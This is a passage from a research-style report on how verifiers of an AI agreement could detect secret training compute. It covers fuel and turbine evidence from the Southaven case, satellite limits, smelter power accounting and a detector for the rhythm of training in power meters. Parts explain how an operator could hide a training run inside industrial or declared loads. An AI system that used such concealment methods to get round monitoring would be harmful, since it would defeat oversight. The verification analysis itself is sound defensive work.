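|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 390,000 cubic meters | A pipeline |
| Diesel | 360,000 liters | 12 road tankers |
| Coal | 620 tonnes | 6 rail cars |

Delivering the diesel for 90 days would take more than a thousand tanker trips, which would be conspicuous at a supposed warehouse. Gas is harder to notice because nothing moves above ground once the pipeline is in place. But the pipeline company measures how much gas each large customer takes, and a new pipeline needs a route, a trench and usually an approval. In 2026, New Mexico blocked the pipeline meant to supply a 2.45 GW plant for one of OpenAI's Stargate sites. Regulators there knew about the planned fuel supply well before it could power any chips.

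These signs are weaker at smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart consider sites with 5,000 chips, which would each draw about 6 MW. Running one on diesel would take little more than one tanker a day, and many ordinary businesses receive as much.

A verifier could also ask who has bought generators. Five manufacturers supplied 94% of the permitted or installed capacity that Thomas could trace, so their sales records would cover most of the American market. But the rest of the market is becoming more varied. Developers have bought used industrial turbines, engines converted from Boeing 747s, and generators from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold one. A 60 MW site needs only two of GE Vernova's 35 MW trailer-mounted turbines, without a spare. GE Vernova has shipped more than 350 of these worldwide and says it can install one in 14 days, so even complete sales records might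 give little warning.

A government may already own engines that could power a data center. Thomas cites an EIA estimate that engines from retired military aircraft at one Air Force base could provide up to 40 GW. Most have been out of use for more than a decade, and their condition is unclear. They would still need to be converted into generators, and a verifier could monitor the few companies that do this work.

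Batteries may help distinguish an AI site from a factory with a similar power plant. A training cluster's load can change faster than gas generators can follow, so many developers add batteries to absorb the swings. Meta's planned plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, includes 176 container-sized battery units for 350 MW of generation. At another of Meta's Ohio sites, Thomas found no permit mentioning batteries but saw containers beside the generators in satellite images.

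Air pollution permits are more informative than company announcements because they often list the model and capacity of each machine. In the United States, a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces major permitting requirements. Epoch AI estimates that diesel generators at a gigawatt-scale data center could reach that limit within hours, which largely restricts them to emergencies. But permits are not always public. Since 2025, Ohio has had a 45-day approval process for on-site plants with no public notice or hearing. A government could also exempt its own secret project from permitting. In Memphis and Southaven, a private company ran dozens of turbines before it had any permit to do so.

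### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI, brought mobile gas generators to its first Colossus data center in Memphis in June 2024. The first chips were running by early September. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports that the company applied in early 2025 for a permit for 15 permanent turbines.

The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, commissioned flights over the site. Photographs from March 2025 showed 35 turbines, according to the NAACP, a civil rights organization that the center represents. Thermal images from April showed that nearly all of them were hot. The software developer Simon Willison cites The Guardian's count of 33 turbines giving off heat, although the mayor of Memphis had said that only 15 were in use.

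None of the turbines had an air permit at the time. County officials said that temporary machines didn't need one, and in July 2025 they approved the 15 permanent turbines. By October, a satellite image showed 12 turbines at the site, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

The company did much the same for Colossus 2, but put the power plant across the state line in Southaven. Earthjustice's *NAACP Threatens Lawsuit Over xAI’s Unpermitted Gas Turbines in Mississippi* puts the combined capacity of the first 27 turbines at up to 495 MW. Mississippi regulators treated them as portable equipment, which could run for a year without a permit. On January 15, 2026, the federal Environmental Protection Agency repeated its long-standing position that such turbines need a permit.

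Nearly two weeks later, a reporter for the news organization Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera near the plant. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 unpermitted turbines were running. Its *Inside the reporting* explains that the reporter could see several very hot exhaust stacks at once, but asked outside experts, including a former federal enforcement chief, to confirm how many turbines were operating.

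| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | Turbines at Southaven |
|---|---|---|
| January | Company statement | 27 |
| Late January | Floodlight's thermal images | 15 running |
| May | State regulators | 46 |
| June | State regulators | 60 |
| July | State regulators | 69 |

Ordinary photographs show how many turbines a site has, and thermal images show how many are running at that moment. Even a good thermal image can miss turbines that are used regularly but are off when it is taken. When the drone flew over, 15 of the 27 turbines were hot, but public records obtained by Floodlight showed that 18 had been in use since at least November.

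Counting turbines also gives only a rough estimate of generating capacity. The first 27 averaged 18 MW. At that average, all 69 would total about 1,270 MW, but Scientific American reports a capacity of about 1,775 MW by July, so the 42 turbines added in 2026 must have averaged about 30 MW. To avoid such an error, an analyst would need to identify the turbine models from permits or from their shape and size.

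The larger figure roughly agrees with an independent estimate of the computers' power needs. Epoch AI put Colossus 2's IT power at 1,246 MW in late 2026. Cooling and other overhead would add 20–40%, bringing the total to 1,500 to 1,740 MW, slightly less than the plant could supply in July. The match isn't exact because a plant needs spare turbines and the two estimates are a few months apart.

The company kept adding turbines after the NAACP sued in April 2026. On July 30, the state agreed to let 13 turbines stay past their one-year limit until the end of the year and set a timetable for removing the others. The company had turned off 11 by August 31, according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026).

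In October a federal judge rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the suit (Earthjustice, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). On October 30 the judge also rejected the company's argument that the turbines were exempt as mobile sources of pollution (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*). The company had separately obtained a permit for 41 permanent turbines at Southaven, with about 1,200 MW of capacity, and the state permit board upheld that permit in November (Ireland, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, 2026).

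The investigators found the extra turbines without access to the site, its meters or its fuel bills, which is encouraging for verifiers. The Southaven plant was also too loud for its neighbors to ignore. An acoustics firm estimated that its low-frequency noise could be 4 to 16 times as loud as the normal background in a quiet suburb, and a $7 million sound wall did little to help.

But these were favorable conditions. Everyone knew where the data centers were, people lived across the street, and the law allowed flights nearby. A foreign government probably wouldn't let a verifier fly a drone beside a secret site, and a plant in a desert might have no neighbors to complain.

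### How small a plant could a satellite detect?

A verifier without permission to fly over a site has to work from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists says gas turbines can be recognized in images with pixels of 50 centimeters or less by their neat rows, round exhaust stacks and square air filters. The federation limited its study mainly to data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings without such obvious features. It also found ordinary satellite images better for following construction than for telling whether a finished site is operating.

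Heat could show whether a plant is running, but public thermal images are coarse. Each thermal pixel from the American Landsat satellites covers a square about 100 meters wide. A turbine stack with an opening of 10 square meters would fill a thousandth of that pixel. If the opening were at 500°C and its surroundings at about 27°C, it would give off about 18 times as much radiation as the same area of ground at the wavelengths Landsat measures. That would raise the pixel's apparent temperature by about 1°C.

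A 60 MW plant with two such stacks in one pixel would add about 2°C to that pixel's temperature. In daytime, a sunlit roof can easily differ from the grass beside it by more than that. An analyst would have a better chance of spotting the plant at night, or in a series of images where the warm spot appeared when the plant started. Military satellites may do much better, but governments don't publish those satellites' detection limits.

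Exhaust gases are also hard to translate into a minimum plant size, because emissions depend so much on the equipment. The NAACP estimated that 33 of the Southaven turbines could emit 2,508 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. If they averaged 18 MW each, a 60 MW plant of the same type would emit about 250 tons. Willison cites a pollution control that cuts nitrogen oxides in the exhaust from 9 to 2 parts per million, which would reduce the total to about 55 tons. Fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it, emit about 92% less than turbines, or roughly 20 tons for a plant of this size.

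A sensor that could detect the first plant might miss the other two, although all three produce the same power. Europe's Sentinel-5P satellite measures nitrogen dioxide, but its pixels are several kilometers across, so its readings would mix a small plant's plume with pollution from nearby traffic and factories. Even at ground level, the source of pollution can be hard to identify. A Southaven resident's air monitors often measured fine particles above the federal daily standard, but the readings didn't show how much came from the turbines.

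Satellite sensors are therefore more useful for checking a suspected plant than for finding a 60 MW one in an industrial region. The cooling equipment may be easier to find. Epoch AI points out that an AI data center has to release its heat outdoors, whatever its power source, and large rows of chillers are visible in good satellite images.

### Power stations that deliver too little

A data center beside an existing power station may need no new generators or fuel deliveries. The verifier can instead compare what the station should produce with what reaches the grid:

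- unexplained power = expected output − the station's own use − deliveries to the grid

A gas-fired station that burns 1,000 MW of fuel at 50% efficiency generates 500 MW. If it uses 15 MW itself and delivers 425 MW to the grid, 60 MW is unexplained. If the verifier's estimate of the efficiency could be 5% too high or too low, the expected output is uncertain by 25 MW, which is too little to account for the gap. At a station four times as large, the uncertainty would be 100 MW, which could hide a 60 MW data center. Meters on the generators would remove most of this uncertainty, because the verifier would no longer have to estimate output from fuel.

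The EIA used plant records in a similar way when it linked small power stations to cryptocurrency mines.

**Nuclear plants.** A reactor can run for well over a year without refueling, so fuel deliveries are almost no help in estimating its daily output. But operators normally keep reactors near full power, which makes the expected output easier to calculate, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes each US reactor's power level every day. At Susquehanna, a 300 MW data center on the plant's side of the meter would reduce the power delivered to the grid by 12%.

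A 60 MW data center would take only 2.4% of the plant's output. Warmer cooling water in summer can change output by about that much, so a verifier would again need readings from the generators. If the operator refused to provide them, the verifier could make a cruder check by measuring the heat carried away by the cooling water. A typical reactor releases about two units of heat for each unit of electricity it generates, whether the electricity goes to the grid or to a data center next door.

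**Hydropower.** A dam burns nothing, but its output depends on the water passing through its turbines:

- power in kilowatts = 9.81 × flow in cubic meters per second × drop in meters × efficiency

With a 100-meter drop and 90% efficiency, generating 60 MW takes 68 cubic meters of water per second. A verifier could estimate the drop from satellite measurements of the reservoir's level and the flow from river gauges downstream, then compare the resulting power estimate with the electricity the station delivers. The estimate would be rough, partly because dams sometimes release water without generating power. This check would work best in a dry season. Most hydropower stations save water for the hours when demand is highest, while a data center needs power all night, so an unexplained steady flow would be suspicious.

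Solar power also needs no fuel, but it is hard to hide. A solar farm that supplies 60 MW on average would need about 240 MW of panels, covering roughly five square kilometers, and very large batteries for the night.

Scher and Thiergart mention naval reactors as a less obvious power source. They write that the US has at least 100, with electrical outputs from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts. They conclude that a state could probably set up hundreds of megawatts in secret for a training run split among several sites, although it would not be easy.

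The comparison shows that compact reactors of a useful size exist, but it probably overstates how much electricity existing ships could spare. On most nuclear-powered ships, much of the reactor's steam drives the propellers directly, so using the reactor's full output for computers would require extra generators. A ship supplying a data center on land would also have to stay in port, connected by heavy cables, for the whole run. Foreign governments already watch naval bases closely, and a carrier or submarine that missed its usual deployments for three months would attract attention.

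A new reactor of the same type on land would be harder to find, because it could run for years on its first load of fuel and might sit inside a closed military base. The site would still have to get rid of its heat. At 30% efficiency, a reactor generating 60 MW of electricity also releases 140 MW of waste heat, and the computers turn the 60 MW of electricity into heat as well. The verifier could look for a base with new cooling towers or a new warm-water outlet large enough to remove 200 MW of heat.

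## Can an industrial site hide a data center's load?

Wasil and colleagues warn that a state could disguise data centers as other energy-intensive facilities. A large factory may already have heavy power lines, a steady load and plenty of waste heat, so new cooling equipment for 200 MW of heat would look much less odd there than at a military base. Meter readings alone can't rule this out, but a verifier can also count the factory's output. If the process needs a known amount of electricity per tonne, the verifier can estimate how much the site should use and ask it to explain a large excess.

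### Electricity per tonne of aluminum

Aluminum smelters are good candidates for this test because they use so much power for a single product. A smelter passes a strong current through alumina (aluminum oxide) dissolved in molten salt, in long rows of tanks called pots. The current runs day and night, because the contents would freeze during a long interruption. The calculation is simple:

- apparent intensity = the site's electricity use ÷ tonnes of aluminum
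- unexplained load = (apparent intensity − expected intensity) × tonnes ÷ hours

Suppose a smelter makes 500,000 tonnes a year at 13.5 MWh per tonne. It would use 6.75 TWh a year, an average load of 770 MW. The assumed intensity is realistic. Argus' *Viewpoint* describes a new smelter in Inner Mongolia that will use 4.65 TWh to make 350,000 tonnes a year, or 13.3 MWh per tonne.

| Hidden load, running all year | H100s with cooling | Apparent intensity (MWh per tonne) | Increase |
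|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.5 | 0 |
| 10 MW | 5,000–6,700 | 13.7 | 1.3% |
| 50 MW | 25,000–33,000 | 14.4 | 6.5% |
| 100 MW | 50,000–67,000 | 15.3 | 13% |

A short project is easy to miss in annual figures. A 60 MW cluster that ran for 90 days would raise intensity by 1.9% for the year but by 7.8% for that quarter. A verifier should therefore ask for monthly or quarterly records.

### How much do honest smelters vary?

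S&P Global (2022) reports two efficiency levels that the Chinese government set for smelters: a benchmark of 13.0 MWh per tonne and a baseline of 13.35. About 10% of the country's capacity was more efficient than the benchmark, and 20% was less efficient than the baseline. At the example smelter, the difference between the two levels is equivalent to 20 MW. An efficient smelter with a 20 MW data center could therefore pass for an average or slightly inefficient one.

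Other published figures are higher. GIZ's *Aluminium smelting with use of low carbon electricity* (2025), a factsheet from Germany's development agency, gives 52.2 gigajoules per tonne, or 14.5 MWh. Compared with that figure, the example smelter would look normal even with 50 MW of hidden computers.

Some of the variation comes from what the figure includes. The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* includes electricity used by the pots, their power conversion and equipment such as pollution controls. It leaves out casting and the plants that make carbon anodes, the blocks that carry current into the pots. A site's main meter may cover all of these. If casting and anode production used 3% as much electricity as smelting, comparing the meter reading with the smelting figure alone would show 23 MW of unexplained load at a site with no data center.

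Comparing a smelter with its own past works better. SunSirs' *Domestic Electrolytic Aluminum Production Remained Stable in the First Half of 2025* reports that China's average intensity fell by only 0.36% in a year, equivalent to 2.8 MW at the example smelter. Individual smelters must vary more than the national average, since pots age and operators replace them, but a sudden rise of 6.5% would still be suspicious. This comparison fails if the data center was already running when the records began.

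The reported output may also be wrong. If the operator overstated production by 6.5%, a 50 MW data center would leave the ratio of electricity to reported output unchanged. Chinese producers could have a reason to understate production. The government limits the country's smelting capacity to about 45 million tonnes a year, and AlCircle's *Aluminium nears 46Mt, exceeds 45Mt cap* reports production close to 46 million. A smelter that hid 2% of its output to stay within a limit would appear to have 16 MW of unexplained load.

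Suppose a verifier knows the output with a standard deviation of 2% and the expected intensity with one of 1.3%. If the errors are independent, they combine to 2.4%, or 18 MW, so a gap would have to reach about 37 MW to exceed two standard deviations. The 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations, which would draw 50 to 65 MW, should therefore show up in quarterly data. The same run spread over a year would draw 12 to 16 MW and probably would not show up.

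### Steel mills, cryptocurrency mines and chip factories

A given hidden load makes up a larger share of a smaller host's consumption, but that host's normal consumption may be harder to predict. The figures for the steel mill and the mine in the next table are illustrative assumptions.

| Host | Normal use | Average load | Increase from a hidden 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum smelter | 500,000 tonnes at 13.5 MWh each | 770 MW | 1.3% |
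| Steel mill with electric furnaces | 1 million tonnes at 0.5 MWh each | 57 MW | 18% |
| Cryptocurrency mine | 5 million trillion guesses a second, at 20 joules per trillion | 100 MW | 10% |

A steel mill's electricity use per tonne depends on its raw materials and on how much rolling and finishing it does, so 18% isn't conclusive by itself. But steel furnaces stop between batches and for maintenance, while a data center would keep drawing power. A verifier could compare the load during these stops with what the mill's other equipment needs. This wouldn't work at a smelter because its pots can't stop for long.

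A cryptocurrency mine's output is its computing speed, which a verifier could estimate from the coins it earns. Older mining machines can use twice as much electricity per guess as new ones, so the verifier would also need to know which models the mine uses to estimate its electricity use. Chip factories' electricity use is even harder to estimate, because the electricity needed for each silicon wafer depends on how many layers the factory builds on it, and a factory may change products often.

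### Old smelters and mines become AI sites

Commercial developers have already shown that industrial power connections suit AI, partly because data centers can pay more for electricity than smelters can. 凤凰网's *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg report, says a new American smelter would need power at about $40 per megawatt-hour to compete, while a data center can operate at about $115.

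The best-documented conversion is in Hawesville, Kentucky, where Century Aluminum closed a smelter in 2022. The data center developer TeraWulf (2026) announced in February that it had bought the site, with an energized substation and about 480 MW of available power. In July, TeraWulf announced that Anthropic had leased the campus for 20 years. The campus will have 401 MW of IT power, with the first part due in the second half of 2027.

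An outsider therefore had at least 17 months' warning, even though the site already had its main grid connection. The warning came from business records of the sale, the lease, and a supply agreement that needs approval from state regulators.

Many other industrial sites could become data centers. SMM's *Alcoa Aims to Sell 10 Closed Sites to Data Center Industry* (2026) reports that the aluminum company is offering mostly former smelters and refineries. AlCircle's *Former Alcoa site in Maryland to be transformed* reports that developers are already building on the site of Alcoa's old Eastalco smelter, and its *Kentucky's former aluminium smelter and uranium plant find new role* reports that they are also building at a former uranium plant. The Information reports that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin uses a substation that a utility built for a Foxconn screen factory that never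 opened.

Data center developers are buying into cryptocurrency mines for the same reason. *A top data center provider is spending $500 million* (Amir, 2026) reports that the developer AiOnX bought a major stake in the mining company Genesis Digital Assets and plans to turn its sites into AI facilities.

Grid applications may reveal only part of the load when an industrial site becomes a data center. Alcoa's Massena East smelter in New York closed in 2014, and a bitcoin company later moved into part of it. 凤凰网 reports plans for a data center of up to 635 MW there. The existing equipment can supply 435 MW, so the developer has applied for only another 200 MW. A verifier who relied on the new application would see less than a third of the planned load. Marcellus Drilling News' *No Gas, All Hydro, Still Banned* (2026) reports that the state's moratorium on large data centers has frozen the project.

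Different agencies may also learn of a conversion at different times. *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026) reports that the owner of the Greenidge mine in New York had asked the grid operator for 200 MW more. The state's environmental regulator said it had received no new application about the change from mining to data center use. A verifier should therefore compare the agencies' files.

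Conversions are now common enough that one is not suspicious by itself, but an undeclared one would be. A verifier's list of disused industrial connections, suggested earlier, would be short for American smelters. USGS's *Aluminum* (2026) lists six in 2025, of which two ran at full capacity, two ran at reduced capacity and two were shut. The two at reduced capacity belong on the list as well, because a half-idle smelter may have hundreds of megawatts to spare.

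### China Hongqiao and its own power plants

Some smelters generate their own electricity, so a verifier can't learn their full load from a utility. A chart in Wood Mackenzie's *How aluminium smelters are weathering energy market volatility* shows that 53% of producers have some exposure to fossil fuels through dedicated power plants. According to Nanshan Aluminium's *2025 Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026), the Chinese company's business runs from thermal power to finished and recycled aluminum.

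A larger example is China Hongqiao, the main aluminum company of the Weiqiao group, which long ran its own grid in Shandong province. Its *2024 Environmental, Social and Governance Report* lists thermal power, mining, alumina, smelting and recycling among its activities, spread over thirteen production bases. It had 6.46 million tonnes of smelting capacity by the end of 2025, according to a brokerage cited in Deutsche Börse's *Aluminum's Supply Shock Is Making China Hongqiao Hard to Sell*.

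At full output and 13.5 MWh per tonne, those smelters would use 87 TWh a year, an average of about 10 GW. That is more than two and a half times Ireland's electricity use. The 90-day training run would add only about 0.6% to the load, so testing the company's total would not reveal it. A verifier would need figures for each smelter.

The company is also moving production to Yunnan, in southwestern China. SMM's *Hongqiao Holdings Relocates 2.176M mt Electrolytic Aluminum Capacity to Yunnan by End-2025* (2026) puts the relocated capacity at 2.176 million tonnes a year, which would need about 3.4 GW at full output. The move may have left spare generators, lines and buildings in Shandong. There is no evidence that Weiqiao uses them for a hidden data center, and it may have closed the generators or found other customers for the power. Outsiders would have to check each site to find out.

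Outsiders can get some information from company reports. China Hongqiao is listed in Hong Kong, whose exchange requires companies to report on their environmental performance. A related company, 宏桥控股, published a *2025 年可持续发展报告* (2026) that has a chapter on energy use, a table of indicators and an independent assurance statement. The International Aluminium Institute's statistics don't show individual companies' use, because the institute combines company data by region and relies on outside sources or estimates for China.

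### Checks that don't depend on the meter

**Raw materials.** CRU's *Industry Report for Project 618* (2025) says each tonne of aluminum takes about 1.9 tonnes of alumina, and GIZ puts the carbon anodes needed at 0.43 tonnes. To account for the electricity of a 50 MW data center, the example smelter would have to claim to have made 32,000 tonnes more aluminum than it did. Making that much would take about 62,000 tonnes of alumina and 14,000 tonnes of anodes, which railways, ports and suppliers would have no record of delivering.

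Stockpiles limit the precision of this check. Two weeks' supply of alumina at the example smelter contains enough aluminum to account for 30 MW over a year, so inspectors would need to measure stocks at the start and end of the period. They should also rely more on alumina deliveries than on shipments of finished metal, because a smelter could mix recycled aluminum into its reported output. CRU estimates that recycled aluminum takes 90–95% less energy than primary aluminum, so counting it as primary would make the smelter's extra electricity use look justified.

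Tracking raw materials is less useful at a company like China Hongqiao, which makes its own alumina. A verifier could track bauxite, the ore refined into alumina, instead of alumina itself. CRU's figures imply 4.75 tonnes of bauxite per tonne of aluminum, while GIZ gives 4.84. Across all of the company's smelters, that 2% difference would correspond to about 190 MW of load.

About half of a smelter's electricity becomes heat, or roughly 385 MW in the example. An extra 50 MW would be hard to detect from orbit, but thermal images could show whether a whole row of pots had gone cold. If a smelter with four equal rows reported full production while one was cold, about 190 MW would be available for other uses.

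**Cooling equipment.** A smelter's pots lose most of their heat to the air through roof vents, whereas computers need chillers or cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a cluster of 10,000 H100e fits in about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a tower beside a building that small is unusual.

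At a smelter, however, the cooling equipment could belong to the casting plant. Cooling 500,000 tonnes of molten aluminum a year to room temperature releases about 17 MW of heat on average. Equipment to remove another 10 MW from a data center might look like part of that plant, but equipment for 50 MW would be several times larger than casting requires.

The Hawesville smelter employed more than 600 people. TeraWulf said in an energy plan filed with Kentucky officials that it expects the data center to need about 95 full-time employees, plus some from Anthropic. If an operator claimed that a site with so few workers was a working smelter, the claim would be easy to question.

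**Inspection.** Inspectors can calculate a smelter's output from the current in its pots, without using the company's production records:

- tonnes per day = pots × current in kiloamps × 24 × 0.3356 × current efficiency ÷ 1,000

One kiloamp can produce 0.3356 kilograms of aluminum in an hour. Current efficiency, the share of the current that ends up producing metal, is typically around 94%. At that efficiency, 360 pots running at 500 kiloamps produce 1,363 tonnes a day, or about 497,000 a year.

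Inspectors could use the same visit to determine where the electricity goes. A smelter converts alternating current from the grid to direct current for its pots, so inspectors can meter the pots separately from everything else. They can then follow the remaining cables from the substation to the casting plant, the anode plant and any building that the operator can't explain.

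## Can secret AI training hide inside a known data center?

To find secret training at a declared data center, inspectors have to find out what the computers are doing. Following the cables, which at a smelter can lead to a building the operator can't explain, leads only to computers that belong there. Energy totals and ordinary utility readings are little help. A faster meter at the site is more promising, because a large training run makes a data center's power rise and fall about once a second.

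### Fast growth as cover

The IEA projection described earlier implies that data centers' electricity use will grow by an average of 93 TWh a year until 2030, which is equivalent to adding 10.6 GW of constant load each year. A secret 300 MW project could power and cool 150,000 to 200,000 H100s, yet it would account for less than 3% of one year's growth. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives a newer projection of roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030, up from 950, which would make the project's share slightly smaller.

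The same is true of a single large company. Microsoft's electricity use rose by 7.2 TWh in the year to June 2025. The 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier would account for less than 2% of that increase.

Some individual sites are also big enough to absorb a project of this size. The run would need only 2.2% of the computing capacity at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, for example.

### Why a site's total energy use isn't enough

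An operator can train a model secretly at a known site without increasing the site's electricity use. Suppose a data center that can draw 100 MW normally averages 70 MW, all of it for inference (answering users' requests). If the operator moves 30 MW of chips from inference to training, the site still draws about 70 MW. Even if the training were added to the usual work, a rise from 65 to 75 MW would stay within the normal range for large AI data centers.

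A verifier might hope to do better by comparing the energy a site used with the computing it declared. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a comparison could miss. They started with an energy balance:

- energy used = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

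A power meter measures only total electricity use. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the chip keeps its data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. On NVIDIA's A100, an older chip than the H100, a trillion 16-bit operations took between 1.10 and 2.19 joules, and a verifier has to accept any figure in that range. An operator whose declared work takes 1.10 joules per trillion operations could therefore use the other 1.09 joules for about 2.1 trillion hidden operations of the least energy-intensive kind, which take 0.51 joules per trillion. Uncertainty about the overhead could hide more.

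The chip also needs time to do the hidden work. In the worst case for the verifier, declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity and leaves 58% free. An A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so hidden 8-bit work could reach 116% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. This 42% share is the worst case because more declared work would leave less free time, and less would narrow the range of honest energy use.

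The 116% figure is an upper limit, because it was calculated with every quantity set to the value most favorable to the operator. The researchers also ran pairs of jobs that used the same amount of energy, one with hidden work and one without. The hidden work reached 41% of the chip's capacity, so the true maximum lies between 41% and 116%.

Extra information lowers the limit considerably. Each row of the table keeps the conditions above it.

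| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it can't rule out, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | up to 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again on the verifier's own chips | up to 34% |
| That the hidden work resembles the parts of a language model that the researchers tested | up to 7.1% |
| That the chip was already warm and running throughout | up to 5.9% |

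The second row also requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no ready-to-use method for measuring it reliably. Without the clock speed, the limit stays close to 100%.

At a site as large as Colossus 2, even 5.9% of peak capacity over 90 days comes to almost 7 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for six of the 10²⁶-operation runs. This is a rough extrapolation, since the researchers measured single chips and don't offer a limit for a whole facility.

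The calculation also assumes that the verifier has confirmed the declared work took place. If an operator declared inference but trained a model instead, its energy use could match the declaration exactly.

### The rhythm of training

Energy totals don't show how power use changes from one second to the next. Large training runs are typically synchronous, meaning that thousands of chips process different batches of data, then combine their results before starting the next step. The chips draw more power while computing than while exchanging data. Because they wait for one another, the whole cluster's power use rises and falls with each step.

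*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) takes its description of this cycle from a 2025 grid stability study by Ko and Zhu. The cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Computing takes up 55–80% of each cycle, and power is about 30% lower during the exchange.

The rhythm should be visible even in a whole building's power draw, because swings that happen in step add up directly. If 10,000 H100s each draw 210 watts less during the exchange, the total falls by 2.1 MW. If each chip instead fluctuated independently by 210 watts, most of the changes would cancel out. The combined fluctuation would grow only with the square root of the number of chips, typically reaching about 21 kW.

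Power use also varies during inference, but normally not at one steady frequency. Users' requests arrive at different times and take different amounts of work, and the software that handles them adds and removes requests at every step.

The IEA reports that server load at AI data centers repeatedly changes by more than 50% of rated capacity within a second. It attributes these swings to both training and model use, so a verifier can't identify training from a large swing alone and has to look for regular repetition. Ko and Zhu found that their simulated training profiles broadly matched public power traces and data center engineers' experience, but they couldn't make a precise comparison because companies keep facility-scale measurements private.

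The UN Economic Commission for Europe has warned that regulators don't know enough about how large facilities use electricity in real time (UN News, *AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide*). The commission is concerned about grid stability, which could give regulators a reason to collect fast measurements whether or not an AI agreement exists.

### Finding a rhythm that drifts

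The frequency of the rhythm changes during a run. One overheated chip or congested network link slows all the other chips, sometimes for hours. A detector that looks for a fixed frequency can therefore miss a training run.

Kimpson and colleagues developed a detector that follows the rhythm as it drifts. They had no power measurements from a real facility, so they simulated two versions of a data center. In one, a large training run used 90% of the AI power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. In the other, inference took the place of the large run. Leaving out small random variations in power, their model of the large run was:

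- power while computing = peak power
- power while exchanging data = 0.7 × peak power
- length of a cycle = 1 ÷ (base frequency × slow drift × random variation)

For inference, they combined a constant load with irregular fluctuations and short bursts of power as the chips began processing new requests. They deliberately made the fluctuations large so that inference would be hard to distinguish from training.

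The detector analyzes five minutes of meter readings at a time.

1. It divides the readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. Together the frames form a spectrogram, a chart of frequency against time.
3. It compares the strength at each frequency with the median for that frame and takes the natural logarithm of the ratio. A frequency 7.4 times as strong as the median scores 2.
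4. It finds the path across the chart with the highest score, after a penalty of one point for each step to a neighboring frequency.
5. It raises an alarm if the path's score is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that only 1% of simulations without the large training run would exceed it.

The path score is:

- path score = (sum of the scores along the path − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

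A training rhythm that scores 2 in every frame has a path score of 2 if it stays at one frequency, and about 1.75 if it moves by one step every fourth frame. Both exceed the threshold of about 0.91, whereas one simulated period of inference scored 0.73. In random noise, the strongest frequency jumps around from frame to frame, so a path that followed it would lose too many points.

There are 23³⁶ possible paths, too many to try one by one, so the detector uses the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the best path without listing them all. Researchers have also used the algorithm to follow drifting signals in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves.

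In simulations, the detector found at least 96% of the large training runs that operators made no attempt to hide, even when the rhythm drifted severely. One simpler test, which looked for a fixed frequency, found 98% of runs without drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

### What kind of meter it takes

The detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

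| Meter setting | Training runs detected |
|---|---|
| 2 to 20 readings a second, without averaging | nearly all |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 1 second | 32% |
| 1 reading a second, without averaging | 33% |
| 1 reading every 2 seconds, without averaging | no better than chance |

Two readings a second are enough only if the meter doesn't filter out fast changes before recording them. A meter with a strong filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range of frequencies.

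Averaging weakens a rhythm because it mixes the high and low parts of the cycle. If the rhythm has a frequency of f cycles a second and the meter averages over τ seconds, the share of the swing that remains is:

- remaining share = |sin(π × f × τ)| ÷ (π × f × τ)

Averaging power readings over half a second leaves 64% of a swing that repeats once a second, and averaging over one second removes it. A utility meter that averages over 15 minutes leaves at most 1/2,800. The 2.1 MW swing from 10,000 chips would shrink to less than 1 kW, in a total load of 15 to 20 MW. The meter would also produce only one reading for every 900 cycles, so no analysis could recover the rhythm from its records.

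| Source of data | What it can show at a known data center |
|---|---|
| Annual or monthly total | Whether the site used more energy than its declared chips could |
| Utility meter, with readings every 15 to 60 minutes | Whether the load still follows users' daily habits |
| Verifier's meter on the site's main supply | Whether most of the site is doing synchronous training |
| Verifier's meters on separate halls or rows | Whether part of the site is doing synchronous training |

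The second row gives only a weak clue, because a site that draws as much power at 4 a.m. as at noon might be processing a large batch of documents instead of training a model.

Grid companies have faster instruments for investigating disturbances, and one near a data center might record the rhythm of training in its power draw. But the instrument would probably measure other customers too, and the verifier would need its raw readings. Installing a dedicated meter would be simpler, if the verifier has permission. A basic meter is enough, and it can clamp around a supply cable without connecting to the operator's computers.

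### When the operator tries to hide the rhythm

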